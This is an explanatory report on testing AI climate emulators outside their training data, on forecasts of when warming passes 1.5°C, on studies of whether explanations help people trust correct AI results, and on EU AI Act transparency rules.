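Researchers can't observe the future climate, but they can test a model under conditions outside its training data and check whether its response makes sense. The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) did this for eight AI climate models from six groups, and *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The project is based on a comparison of physics-based atmosphere models that began in 1989, which helped Gleckler's team find the fault in the clouds.

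Each group trained its model only on the ERA5 reanalysis, with one exception using the years 1979 to 2014. The models then simulated the atmosphere from late 1978 to the end of 2024, so 2015–2024 served as a test on years outside the training data. Their inputs during the simulation were monthly observed ocean temperatures and sea ice, along with the seasonal cycle of sunlight, and they computed the rest. Each group submitted five runs so that others could separate a model's typical behaviour from chance weather. The exception was DLESyM, whose training data ran to mid-2016 and so included the first 18 months of the test period.

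The AI models reproduced the past climate well. Their average temperatures, winds and humidity were typically closer to ERA5 than those of GFDL-CM4, the physics-based model used for comparison. They also reproduced most of the effect of El Niño on temperatures around the world. But the comparison favours the AI models, because they learned from ERA5 and the developers of GFDL-CM4 did not tune it to match ERA5. The available GFDL-CM4 run also ends in 2014, so it covers only years the AI models trained on.

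The groups then repeated the simulation, once with the whole ocean surface 2°C warmer and once with it 4°C warmer. Physics-based models and theory agree that the air over the sea should warm about as much as the water, and the air over land should warm more.

| Model | Group | Warming in 2015–2024 | Response to a warmer ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM, NeuralGCM-HRD | Google Research | Captured fairly well | Close to GFDL-CM4 |
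| DLESyM | University of Washington and NVIDIA | Captured fairly well | Close to GFDL-CM4 |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | ArchesWeather team | Captured fairly well | Warming, but no extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) | Too weak | Too little warming over the ocean, and cooling over land |
| cBottle-1.3 | NVIDIA | Too weak | Too little warming over the ocean, and cooling over land |
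| MD-1.5 | University of Maryland | Too weak | Too little warming over the ocean, and cooling over land |

The cooling is implausible, since a warmer ocean sends warmer and moister air over the continents. The three models that predicted cooling over land had also most clearly underestimated the warming of the past decade, so the ordinary test on unseen years did reveal a problem with them. But that test was not sufficient, because the two ArchesWeather models followed the recent warming fairly well and still missed the extra warming over land.

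Henn and colleagues looked for a technical cause. Ocean temperature has no value over land, so each group has to fill one in. Some used a constant and left it unchanged when they warmed the ocean, so the input might have indicated that the land had stayed cool. This could explain why cBottle and MD-1.5 cooled the land. However, the ArchesWeather models also used a constant and didn't cool the land, while ACE2.1-ERA5 used a different method and did. The cause remains unknown, and the test alone does not show developers what to repair.

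*Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations* (2026) notes that the test's uniformly warmer ocean, with everything else unchanged, is physically unrealistic, and that the true response is unknown. A model could fail this test and still be useful for the next few years. But a warmer ocean also warms the land in realistic climate change, so a model that gets the sign of this effect wrong is unfit for projecting the climate of 2060. This kind of test can replace understanding of the network, but it still relies on understanding of the climate. Here, with no observations for comparison, researchers needed knowledge of the atmosphere to judge the result wrong.

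### Carbon dioxide as a clock

AIMIP left the CO2 level out of the models' inputs because a model could use it to identify the year. CO2 has risen almost every year since 1979, so each year has its own value. A model could then learn that a large El Niño occurred at one level and a cool spell at another, which would improve its score on the training years without teaching it anything about the atmosphere.

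A small example shows why this shortcut is hard to detect. Suppose that t years after 1979 the ocean has warmed by 0.02t °C, CO2 has risen by 2t parts per million, and the land has warmed by 0.03t °C. Two formulas describe the land equally well:

land warming = 1.5 × ocean warming

land warming = 0.015 × rise in CO2

Both formulas give 0.9°C after 30 years, and no test on the historical record can distinguish them. But if someone warms the ocean by another 4°C without changing CO2, the first formula adds 6°C to the land temperature and the second adds nothing.

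Earlier versions of ACE, the atmosphere model from Ai2, had a similar problem. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) reported that the model reproduced global temperature trends over 80 years, but that its separate responses to ocean temperature and CO2 were "not entirely realistic". One version, ACE2-SHiELD, learned from a physics-based model, SHiELD. When researchers gave ACE2-SHiELD the observed ocean temperatures but held CO2 at its 1979 level, the air near the ground warmed by only about 0.3°C between 1980 and 2020. In SHiELD, the air kept warming because the ocean did, whereas ACE2-SHiELD had wrongly linked much of that ocean-driven warming to CO2.

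ACE2.1-ERA5 reproduced the observed warming trend poorly in AIMIP, whereas a nearly identical older model that received CO2 had matched it. Henn and colleagues think the missing CO2 input probably explains the difference. The older model had passed the trend test partly by using CO2 as a shortcut, and removing the shortcut exposed the weakness. Without CO2 as an input, AIMIP cannot show how these models respond to it. The models can also infer the year from ocean temperature, though less reliably, because its slow rise is small compared with its seasonal and year-to-year swings.

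Including CO2 as an input does not guarantee that a model keeps up with a warming climate either. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, tested a version of ACE2 that received CO2 and had trained on 1940–1995 and most of 2011–2022. For 1996–2010, years left out of its training, its northern-winter land temperatures averaged 0.35°C too low and resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier. In the eastern United States the lag was about 30 years. The model had trained on warmer years than these, so it did not have to extrapolate to warmer conditions than it had seen. Landsberg and Barnes think the results were pulled towards the average of the training data, which centred on about 1975.

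They found a similar lag in two weather models, FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather, even in forecasts only two days ahead. In nine-day forecasts for 2020–2025, FourCastNet's hottest 10 per cent of temperatures were 0.91°C too low on average, while its coldest 10 per cent were nearly right. A planner who used such a model to estimate heat risk would underestimate it at the highest temperatures, where accuracy matters most.

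One remedy is to make the model less dependent on any single input. In *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) hid up to 20 of the model's 43 weather and ocean inputs at random during each training step, so the model had to predict the atmosphere from the rest. They also subtracted the global average surface temperature from all the temperature inputs and supplied that average separately, which made the link between the sea surface and the air easier to learn.

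They compared two models that both used this subtraction, one with masking and one without. The warming trend for 2015–2024 was 0.28°C per decade too low without masking and 0.18°C per decade too low with it. Masking reduced average errors for 47 of 51 output variables over the full 46-year simulation, but the total amount of water in the air drifted further from ERA5 in the test period. The experiment supports the idea that the original model relied too heavily on a few inputs, but even the model with masking does not yet follow recent warming accurately.

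### Too little spread, and a trial 6,000 years ago

Planners need the range of possible outcomes as well as the average. A city that designs its drains or hospitals for typical years will struggle in extreme ones. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the AIMIP models with five physics-based ones. It separates variation among runs of the same model, which represents natural fluctuations, from variation between models, which represents differences in how they simulate the atmosphere. The figures below are variances of monthly air temperature over land, in squared degrees.

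| Source of variation | AI models, past climate | Physics-based models, past climate | AI models, ocean 2°C warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among runs of one model | 2.37 | 2.84 | 2.60 |
| Between models | 0.73 | 2.18 | 1.42 |

The AI models produced milder extremes than the physics-based group, in which the hottest 1 per cent of months began at a temperature more than 1°C higher. To see which group was more accurate, Landsberg and colleagues checked where each ERA5 value fell within each group's range. If a range is right, the values should fall in each tenth of it equally often. ERA5 values fell too often at the edges of the AI models' range, which was therefore too narrow, and too often in the middle of the physics-based range, which was too wide. The physics-based group had the larger error. This result again favours models trained on ERA5, but it also means that the physics-based spread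 is an imperfect standard.

Durán and Formanek count robustness as evidence of reliability, but their argument requires models that differ enough for agreement to be more than luck. The AIMIP models don't meet this condition, because the variance between them is small for the past only because they all learned from the same data. When the ocean warmed by 2°C, the variance roughly doubled, although the estimate ranged from 0.78 to 1.70 as the team varied the months and left out one model at a time. Officials would be misled if they took the models' agreement about the past as a measure of confidence in their projections.

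Past climates offer another kind of test. About 6,000 years ago, in the mid-Holocene, the Earth's orbit produced a different seasonal pattern of sunlight from today's. Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, trained an ocean emulator on a pre-industrial simulation from the physics-based climate model CESM2, then gave it the winds and heat from CESM2's mid-Holocene simulation. They compared the emulator's results with the ocean in that same CESM2 simulation, so the study tested the emulator, not CESM2.

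This period is a useful test because its conditions follow a different pattern without being extreme. In any region, at most 0.01 per cent of the ocean's temperature and salinity values lay outside the range of the training simulation, compared with up to 0.7 per cent in a simulation with rising CO2. A failure therefore can't be attributed to temperatures above the training range.

The emulator reproduced the large-scale pattern of change near the surface and the shift in the seasons, but underestimated both. It failed to reproduce slow changes in the deep ocean, which stores heat and carbon for centuries. Subel and Zanna also followed the emulator through its training and found that its error in the familiar climate could level off while its response to the new climate was still wrong. A low error did not rule out wrong sensitivities, as in the Lorenz-63 system, where explanations were worst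 in places where forecasts were best. Developers who stop training when the usual score stops improving may choose a model that responds badly to change.

### What a parent model can check

A modelling group can run the parent model at any level of CO2, so it can test an emulator even on climates that nobody has observed.

*ACE2-SOM* (2024) describes an early success of this approach. The emulator, a version of ACE joined to a very simple ocean, learned from SHiELD simulations with present-day, doubled and quadrupled CO2. It then reproduced a simulation with tripled CO2 that was not in its training data, including the heaviest rainfall. In all these simulations, though, the ocean had already warmed to match the CO2. The emulator therefore had to interpolate between climates in its training data, which is easier than predicting how the climate gets from one to another.

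A harder test, in which researchers abruptly quadrupled CO2, revealed the emulator's weakness. SHiELD's lower atmosphere warmed slowly, held back by the cool ocean, but the emulator's jumped to its final, hot state within about 90 days, with no source for the extra energy. Its rainfall also dropped by almost 1 millimetre a day, about ten times the drop in SHiELD.

Testing revealed the emulator's rainfall error. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, could explain the error because they understood one part of the emulator well, a fixed correction step that keeps the water budget balanced. The emulator had added moisture to the air far too quickly while evaporation had risen only modestly, so the correction step reduced rainfall to balance the budget.

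The remedy was better training data. SHiELD had never produced a cool ocean under high CO2 or a warm ocean under low CO2 for the emulator to learn from, so Clark and colleagues ran nine new five-year simulations in which the two varied independently. The ocean warmed steadily by 1°C a year. Every 30 days, the CO2 level jumped to

CO2 = 2ⁿ × central level

where n was a random number between −2 and 2 and the central level was one, two or four times the present. CO2 could thus be anything from a quarter of the present level to 16 times it. No real atmosphere would behave like this, which is the point: CO2 no longer works as a clock, and the emulator has to learn what it does.

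| Test | Older ACE models | ACE2S-SHiELD+, trained with the new simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Observed ocean, CO2 fixed at the 1979 level | Far too little warming | Close to SHiELD |
| Ocean 4°C warmer | Land cools | Typical error of 0.22°C against SHiELD |
| CO2 quadrupled overnight | Air adjusts far too fast | Close to SHiELD |

The new model needed about a quarter fewer training samples than either of the older ones. To find out which change mattered, Clark and colleagues trained versions that lacked the random-CO2 data or a rule that conserves energy. The model adjusted too quickly without the new data, even when the rule forced its energy to balance, but roughly conserved energy when trained with the data and without the rule. In this case, a wider range of training conditions helped more than a built-in law of physics.

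The model can still behave unexpectedly after centuries of stable simulation. Three of four 1,000-year simulations stayed stable. In the fourth, water almost vanished from the stratosphere in year 506, and the global average temperature then rose by 1.6°C in about eight years. The cause is unknown. All four simulations would have appeared stable in a 500-year test.

Even a perfect score against the parent establishes "fidelity to the reference, not to Earth", as Beucler and colleagues write. A flawless emulator of CESM2 would have copied the excessive warming caused by CESM2's faulty cloud formula. An emulator also can't show the effect of anything its developers left out. ACE2S-SHiELD+ does not take aerosols as an input, so it cannot predict what would happen if countries cleaned up their air pollution.

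Trust therefore passes along a chain like the one Durán and Formanek describe. An assessment author can rely on the emulator because it matches the parent model, and on the parent because scientists have compared it with observations and traced many of its errors to particular formulas. This doesn't require anyone to understand the emulator's network, as long as someone has good reasons for trusting the parent.

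### The years left until 1.5°C

In January 2023, Noah Diffenbaugh and Elizabeth Barnes published *Data-driven predictions of the time remaining until critical global warming thresholds are reached*, which used a neural network to predict when the world would pass the Paris Agreement's temperature limits. The prediction drew wide press coverage. The study is a useful case because it combines training on simulations, a test on real measurements and explanation maps.

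Diffenbaugh and Barnes trained their networks on maps of annual temperature from many physics-based climate models. For each map, the networks learned to predict how many years remained until that simulation reached a given level of global warming, giving a central estimate and a range. The correct answers were known because the simulations run to 2100. The team tested the networks on simulations kept out of training, then applied them to maps of observed temperatures, which had not been used to build the networks.

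The method assumes that the real world behaves enough like the simulations for the same patterns to mean the same thing in both. A test on simulations not used in training cannot check this, because all the simulations come from physics-based models and may share errors. So Diffenbaugh and Barnes also tested the networks on a warming level that the world had already reached. The networks' estimate from observed maps for 1980 to 2021 was that warming would reach 1.1°C in 2022, with a likely range of 2017 to 2027, and this was about right. This is better evidence than a score on simulations, but it covers only one threshold in one history, and the maps from successive years are far from independent.

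For 1.5°C, the central estimate was between 2033 and 2035. In an intermediate-emissions scenario, the one-standard-deviation range, which should contain the answer about two times in three, was 2028 to 2039. This agreed with earlier assessments. The result for 2°C was more controversial. Even in a scenario where emissions fall quickly, the networks predicted a substantial chance of reaching 2°C, with a likely range of 2044 to 2065. In 2021 the IPCC had judged warming above 2°C unlikely in that scenario.

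The explanation maps showed that the networks relied more on some regions than others, which helps to answer the worry that they had merely learned to track the global average. The maps could also point scientists to possible faults. Physics-based models have had difficulty reproducing recent temperature trends in the eastern tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean, so heavy reliance on those areas would be a reason for caution. But the maps do not show whether 2034 is a better estimate than 2030. Barnes also helped show that such maps depend strongly on the choice of baseline.

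Two follow-ups appeared in December 2024. In one, Barnes, Diffenbaugh and the climate scientist Sonia Seneviratne applied the approach to separate land regions, using observed data to adjust networks trained on simulations. They expected 34 regions to pass 1.5°C of regional warming by 2040, and 31 of those to pass 2°C by then. In the other, Diffenbaugh and Barnes estimated a 50% chance that global warming would exceed 2°C even if the world reached net-zero emissions in the 2050s. Neither is an independent check on the 2023 forecast, since both use closely related methods.

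Temperatures have since risen faster than the central estimate implied. The World Meteorological Organization put 2024 at about 1.55°C above the pre-industrial level, the first calendar year above 1.5°C. Europe's Copernicus climate service put 2025 at 1.47°C. Single years do not settle the matter, because El Niño and other natural swings can add or subtract a tenth of a degree or more. For the long-term level, Piers Forster and colleagues estimated in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024* that human activity had caused 1.36°C of warming by 2024, and that this was increasing by 0.27°C per decade. At that rate, the figure for 2026 is about 1.41°C, and the crossing comes after

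(1.50 − 1.36) ÷ 0.027 ≈ 5 years

or around 2029. In January 2026 Copernicus likewise said that long-term warming could reach 1.5°C by the end of the decade.

A crossing in 2029 would be four to six years earlier than the networks' central estimate but still within their range, so it would count only slightly against them. A crossing in 2034 would not have supported them much, because simpler methods had given similar dates. The networks differed most from the IPCC in their forecast for 2°C with rapidly falling emissions. That forecast would be a far more informative test, but its result will not be known until the middle of the century, and only if emissions do fall that quickly.

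## Do explanations lead people to trust the right results?

The explanation maps that Diffenbaugh and Barnes published with their 1.5°C forecast may have made some readers more confident in it. Explanations help people who rely on a model only if they lead those people to trust its right results more and its wrong results less.

Many studies measure only whether explanations raise confidence, which is not enough to show that people trust the right results. In a hypothetical case, an adviser has to decide which of ten machine-learned rainfall maps to use, when five are sound and five are badly wrong. Explanations that raised the adviser's confidence in all ten equally would not help with that decision.

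| | Sound maps accepted | Wrong maps accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| With explanations | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 6 of 10 |

With explanations, the adviser accepts nine maps instead of five, so trust has increased greatly, but the decisions are no better.

### Measuring trust and reliance

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people to rate it. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) reports an experiment in which people judged loan applications with help from an accurate model and a flawed one. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones. The study had only 15 participants across four groups, too few to establish much. Even with thousands of participants, average ratings like these would not show whether explanations helped people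 tell the accurate model from the flawed one.

What a rating means also depends on how researchers define trustworthiness. *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts* (McGovern, 2025) defines it as a person's assessment of whether something should be trusted. Under this definition, a forecaster who rates a tool's trustworthiness 8 out of 10 is giving an opinion, and that rating may be much higher than the tool deserves.

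To measure reliance, researchers watch what people do with results whose correctness is already known. They count how many right results people accept and how many wrong ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, combine the two counts in one figure:

false trust = wrong results accepted ÷ all results accepted

For the adviser, false trust is 40 per cent (2/5) without explanations and 44 per cent (4/9) with them. Some experiments instead measure understanding, by asking people to predict what the model will do next.

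### What weather forecasters ask for

The research closest to climate science comes largely from AI2ES, an institute for trustworthy AI in weather and climate funded by the US National Science Foundation. Its researchers study forecasters, who have to decide quickly whether to believe a new tool. Harrison, McGovern and colleagues (2025) note in *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology* that the literature often blames forecasters' apparent reluctance to use machine learning on its opacity. If opacity were the main obstacle, forecasters should want explanations of how a model works.

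Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, asked 16 forecasters at the US National Weather Service to rate 20 kinds of information about a new tool as essential, useful or unnecessary. At least half called 13 of them essential, either for learning the tool or for using it. These included how the tool compares with observations, how it fails, and what its inputs are. Fewer than half said the same of attribution heatmaps and rankings of the most important inputs.

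In interviews of about an hour and a half, each forecaster then examined one of two experimental tools. One predicts large hail and the other what type of storm will form. The forecasters rated the tool from 0 to 10 after a short introduction, read six more pieces of information while thinking aloud, and rated it again.

| Information | Raised trust | No effect | Lowered trust |
|---|---|---|---|
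| How well past forecasts matched observations | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Which machine-learning technique it uses | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| What data it learned from (14 answers) | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Who developed it | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Interactive display (storm tool only) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| What its inputs are (hail tool only) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Comparison with an official hail forecast (hail tool only) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Results when fed by a different weather model (storm tool only) | 4 | 3 | 2 |

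First ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three forecasters declined to give one because they knew too little. Final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9. None of the items was an attribution map, so the study is more about disclosure and testing than explanation methods. It also cannot show whether the forecasters' trust was warranted, because almost everything they read raised their ratings and the study included no faulty tool whose rating should have fallen.

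Even forecasters who gave high ratings wanted to test the tool themselves. One raised their rating from 2 to 8 but still would not trust the tool fully without personal experience. Another said that using a tool once or twice would not be enough. Cains and colleagues describe trust as growing in overlapping stages, in which forecasters first encounter a tool, then explore its past forecasts outside their shifts, and finally watch how it performs in real weather.

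An explanation might be most useful when a result looks odd. One forecaster noticed that the storm tool predicted a supercell, a rotating and often dangerous storm, behind the main line of storms, where it seemed out of place. The forecaster wanted to know which inputs had caused this prediction and look them up. An attribution could have listed them, and the forecaster would then have checked them against other data. Another forecaster wanted to learn how the tool derived its probabilities, but during training before the storm season rather than on the day of a dangerous storm.

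*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) combined these 16 interviews with 13 more about coastal fog. Several forecasters cared more about how well a product performed than about how its developers had built it. In the storm interviews, one forecaster said "I don't trust black boxes", while another was happy to use a model that performed well without knowing what was in it.

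The machine-learning label made little difference to most of the 29 forecasters. The researchers did not at first tell 12 of them that the product used machine learning, and none of the 12 thought less of it when they found out. One forecaster said they would probably assume a machine-learning product was better, but admitted this was the wrong way to think about it. None said they opposed using the technology, though forecasters who did may have declined the interview or kept quiet in front of the researchers.

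Forecasters give a lot of weight to a model's track record, but their impressions don't always match it. McGovern describes a spring 2024 exercise in which forecasters and researchers compared week-ahead forecasts from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet with those of the Global Forecast System (GFS), the main American physics-based model. The participants rated GFS best on 11 of 20 days and GraphCast best on four. Objective scores favoured GFS less often than the participants did. McGovern suggests that they liked its more realistic detail, which can make a map convincing but doesn't prove that the forecast is right.

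### Experts who advise on climate

Experts who advise on the climate of the 2050s have to do so before they can see which projections are right. Nesta's *Building trustworthy AI tools for climate scientists* describes a workshop with experts from the UK Met Office, who advise clients such as the Greater London Authority and Transport for London. The experts assessed several answers to a typical client question about which climate data are best for judging London's risk of floods and extreme heat by the 2050s. The answers were labelled as coming from AI or from human experts, or had no stated source.

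Each expert rated their trust in every answer and highlighted up to three pieces of information in it. Nesta sorted the highlights into six factors. The experts most often chose level of detail, relevance to the question and credibility of the source. They chose transparency (such as citing references) and accuracy less often. They trusted AI answers less when the answers did not identify their sources.

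Climate experts can care about accuracy and still judge an answer by its source, because they can recognise a known institution at a glance, while checking statistics against the original reports takes time. It is also reasonable to ask who produced an answer when there is no outcome to check it against. But a detailed answer with a respected name on it can still be wrong. The workshop did not measure whether the experts picked the better answers, and Nesta does not say how many experts took part.

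There is very little direct evidence on climate policymakers. The forecaster studies and the workshop all involved specialists, and none tested whether officials or planners make better decisions when a machine-learned projection comes with an explanation. Other fields have stronger experiments, but their participants and tasks are further from climate policy.

### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

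Palod and colleagues tested whether written explanations help people spot an AI system's mistakes. They showed high-school graduates eight problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. The problems were generally too hard for the participants to solve, so the participants had to rely on whatever came with the answer. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The team assigned 25 people to each of five conditions.

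| What people saw with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether they are right or wrong. Their data fit this conclusion for the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but not for the full reasoning text, with which people accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. False trust was highest, at 47.3 per cent, among people who saw no explanation, and lowest, at 40.9 per cent, among those who saw arguments on both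 sides. Each acceptance rate in the table is based on only about 100 judgements, so a seven-point gap between two groups could easily be chance.

Participants found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 56.5 per cent for the full reasoning text. But a different model had written the one-sided arguments afterwards, so they could not have described how DeepSeek R1 reached its answers. When participants found the reasoning text helpful, they accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers and judged 55.8 per cent correctly, whereas when they found it unhelpful, they accepted far fewer and judged 66.7 per cent correctly.

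An official who reads a language model's fluent account of a projection is in a similar position to these participants, because the official usually can't check the result either. But officials can consult advisers and take weeks over a decision. A published projection has also normally passed some tests, whereas half of the answers given to participants were wrong by design. The easiest idea to carry over is presenting the case against a result alongside the case for it, as good scientific advisers already do.

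### Explanations that are partly wrong

Tests on invented climates found that even the best explanation methods were imperfect. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such errors matter to people who use explanations. Their 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw irregular curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one particular bump pointed up or down. Each curve had other bumps of similar size, so participants needed the explanation, a highlighted stretch of the curve, to know where to look.

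The team shifted the highlight so that it covered the true location completely for one group and only partly for three others. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's decision for 20 more. Someone who guessed would get about half right.

| Overlap between highlight and true location | Predictions correct | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
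| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The difference between the first two groups is inconclusive. But at 70 per cent overlap, people did little better than guessing, even though most of the highlight was still in the right place. Nobody in the two lowest groups predicted more than 75 per cent of the decisions. Even perfect explanations helped only some participants, and the rest stayed close to chance.

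Participants also rated the explanations, but their ratings were related to the accuracy of their predictions only when the explanations were fully correct. An agency that asks its staff whether explanation maps are helpful would therefore learn least when the maps are misleading.

These percentages do not translate into climate benchmark scores, which measure correlation across a whole map. Baer and colleagues also designed the task so that participants had no background knowledge to draw on. Expertise could either reduce the harm or hide it. A climate scientist might notice that a highlighted region makes no physical sense, but might also think of a physical explanation for a region that the model never used.

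### Good writing about bad forecasts

Explanation methods produce numbers that many people can't interpret, so some developers ask a language model to turn them into prose. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this with forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use. A model made of decision trees produced the forecasts, SHAP calculated how much each input contributed to each forecast, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations. In an earlier study, explanations of this kind had scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for quality.

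The readers were also language models, which stood in for people and made 2,730 judgements. When they estimated the size of the forecast's error, they were right 41.7 per cent of the time with the data and SHAP values, and 39.2 per cent when they also had the written explanation. Three other tasks showed small gains that could be due to chance. In one of these, readers given an explanation written for a different week were about as accurate and as confident as readers given the correct one.

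The most worrying result came when the team altered the record of past consumption so that it no longer fitted the season, which made the forecasts unreliable. Readers recognised 30 per cent of these forecasts as unreliable without written explanations, but only 15 per cent with them. The explanations described the SHAP values faithfully, but they made forecasts based on false inputs sound reasonable.

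A similar problem could arise with climate projections. An explanation method would return a neat map even for an AI climate model that wrongly cools the land when the ocean warms, and a language model could write a sensible-sounding paragraph about the map. But the experiment provides no evidence about human readers. It applies most directly to agencies that use language models to screen or summarise forecasts.

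Studies with human participants have found mixed results. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Sérgio Jesus and colleagues in which people made less accurate decisions with explanations from LIME and SHAP than with the raw data alone. Baer and colleagues cite other studies in which explanations made people less likely to over-rely on AI and improved their decisions. The effect seems to depend on the task and on whether the reader can use the explanation to check something.

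### Trust through intermediaries

Policymakers rarely look at a model's output themselves. To judge that output, a minister setting a budget for flood defences would need to compare several models, know where each fails and weigh them against observations, and few ministers have the training or time. They rely on specialists to do this. In the United States, National Weather Service forecasters have sole authority to issue official watches and warnings, so residents act on a forecaster's assessment of many tools. Met Office scientists do similar work for London's transport planners, and IPCC authors do it for governments.

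These intermediaries are therefore the people who most need a technical explanation. They can compare an attribution map with other evidence, ask the developers about it, and discard the result if it fails these checks. Passing the map on to a minister could do harm. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which people identified birds with help from an AI. Incorrect explanations made participants less accurate, especially non-experts. It is more useful for a minister to know why the adviser relies on the result and which tests it has failed.

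This arrangement also concentrates the risk. A forecaster's misplaced trust in a tool affects one warning and soon becomes obvious, but if scientists writing an assessment wrongly trust an emulator, every government that uses the assessment inherits the mistake, possibly for years. These scientists cannot build trust as forecasters do, by watching a tool through many storms. The nearest substitute is practice on cases with known answers, such as an emulator's results for a scenario that its parent model has also run.

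People who trust an agency do not automatically trust a new method it adopts. The Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* reports a survey of more than 6,000 adults, around 80 per cent of whom would be confident making decisions based on physics-based forecasts. According to TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast*, 30 per cent were "very confident" in physics-based forecasts, compared with 11 per cent for AI forecasts. These figures describe attitudes to a method in general, so they do not show whether people would reject a particular AI forecast that the agency had tested and endorsed.

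Researchers could directly test whether explanations lead climate advisers to trust the right results. They could take projections from the eight AI models that simulated a warmer ocean, some of which wrongly cooled the land, and hide the models' names. Half of the advisers would receive explanation maps with the projections, and the other half would receive only the projections and the usual test scores. The researchers would then count how many sound and faulty projections each group recommended to officials.

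## What do laws and government rules require?

The European Union's AI Act and US federal rules on science cover particular uses of AI and particular kinds of government evidence. Some of these rules require published source code, while others require written instructions, a person who can overrule the system, or reasons for a decision. None of them requires anyone to attach an explanation map to a climate projection. The same flood model can fall under several of these rules or none, depending on who uses it and for what.

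### How the EU sorts AI systems

The AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies to those who supply or use AI in the EU. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the Act as risk-based. The duties depend mainly on what a system is for, so a small model that ranks job applicants is subject to stricter rules than a large neural network that simulates the ocean.

| Class | Examples | Main consequence |
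|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Manipulation that causes serious harm | Nobody may sell or use it |
| High-risk | Hiring, credit scoring, safety components of power networks | Testing, documentation, logs, human oversight, instructions for users |
| Limited risk | Chatbots, synthetic images | People must be able to tell that AI is involved |
| Minimal risk | Most other systems | Few or no specific duties |

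Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses. The list includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, courts and elections, but not climate or weather modelling.

The duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

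The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The supplier's instructions must give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, any foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy, and the arrangements for human oversight. A warmer climate is surely one of those circumstances for a tool trained on past rainfall.

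Two items on the list come close to requiring an explanation, though both are required only "where applicable". They are the system's capacity to provide information "relevant to explain its output" and information that helps users interpret the output. The article doesn't name any explanation method or set a standard of faithfulness, so a supplier might comply by clearly describing what the output means and when it tends to be wrong.

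According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, people affected by a decision have the right to ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* includes the accompanying recital, which refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output.

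A bank could probably satisfy this right by telling an applicant that a credit score decided the outcome and that missed payments were the main reason, but probably not by providing a chart of Shapley values without that statement. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the information must let people challenge a decision effectively.

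The 2026 amendment does not postpone Article 86, so the right has formally applied since August 2026. But it is unclear whether anyone can use it before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until then.

### A research model, a power network and a flood score

The Act does not cover an AI climate model that a university trains purely for research. Article 2(6), as reproduced by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), excludes systems and models built and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". The exclusion also covers their output, so the model probably stays outside the Act even if a ministry reads the university's projections. One reason for the exclusion, given in Recital 25, is respect for the freedom of science.

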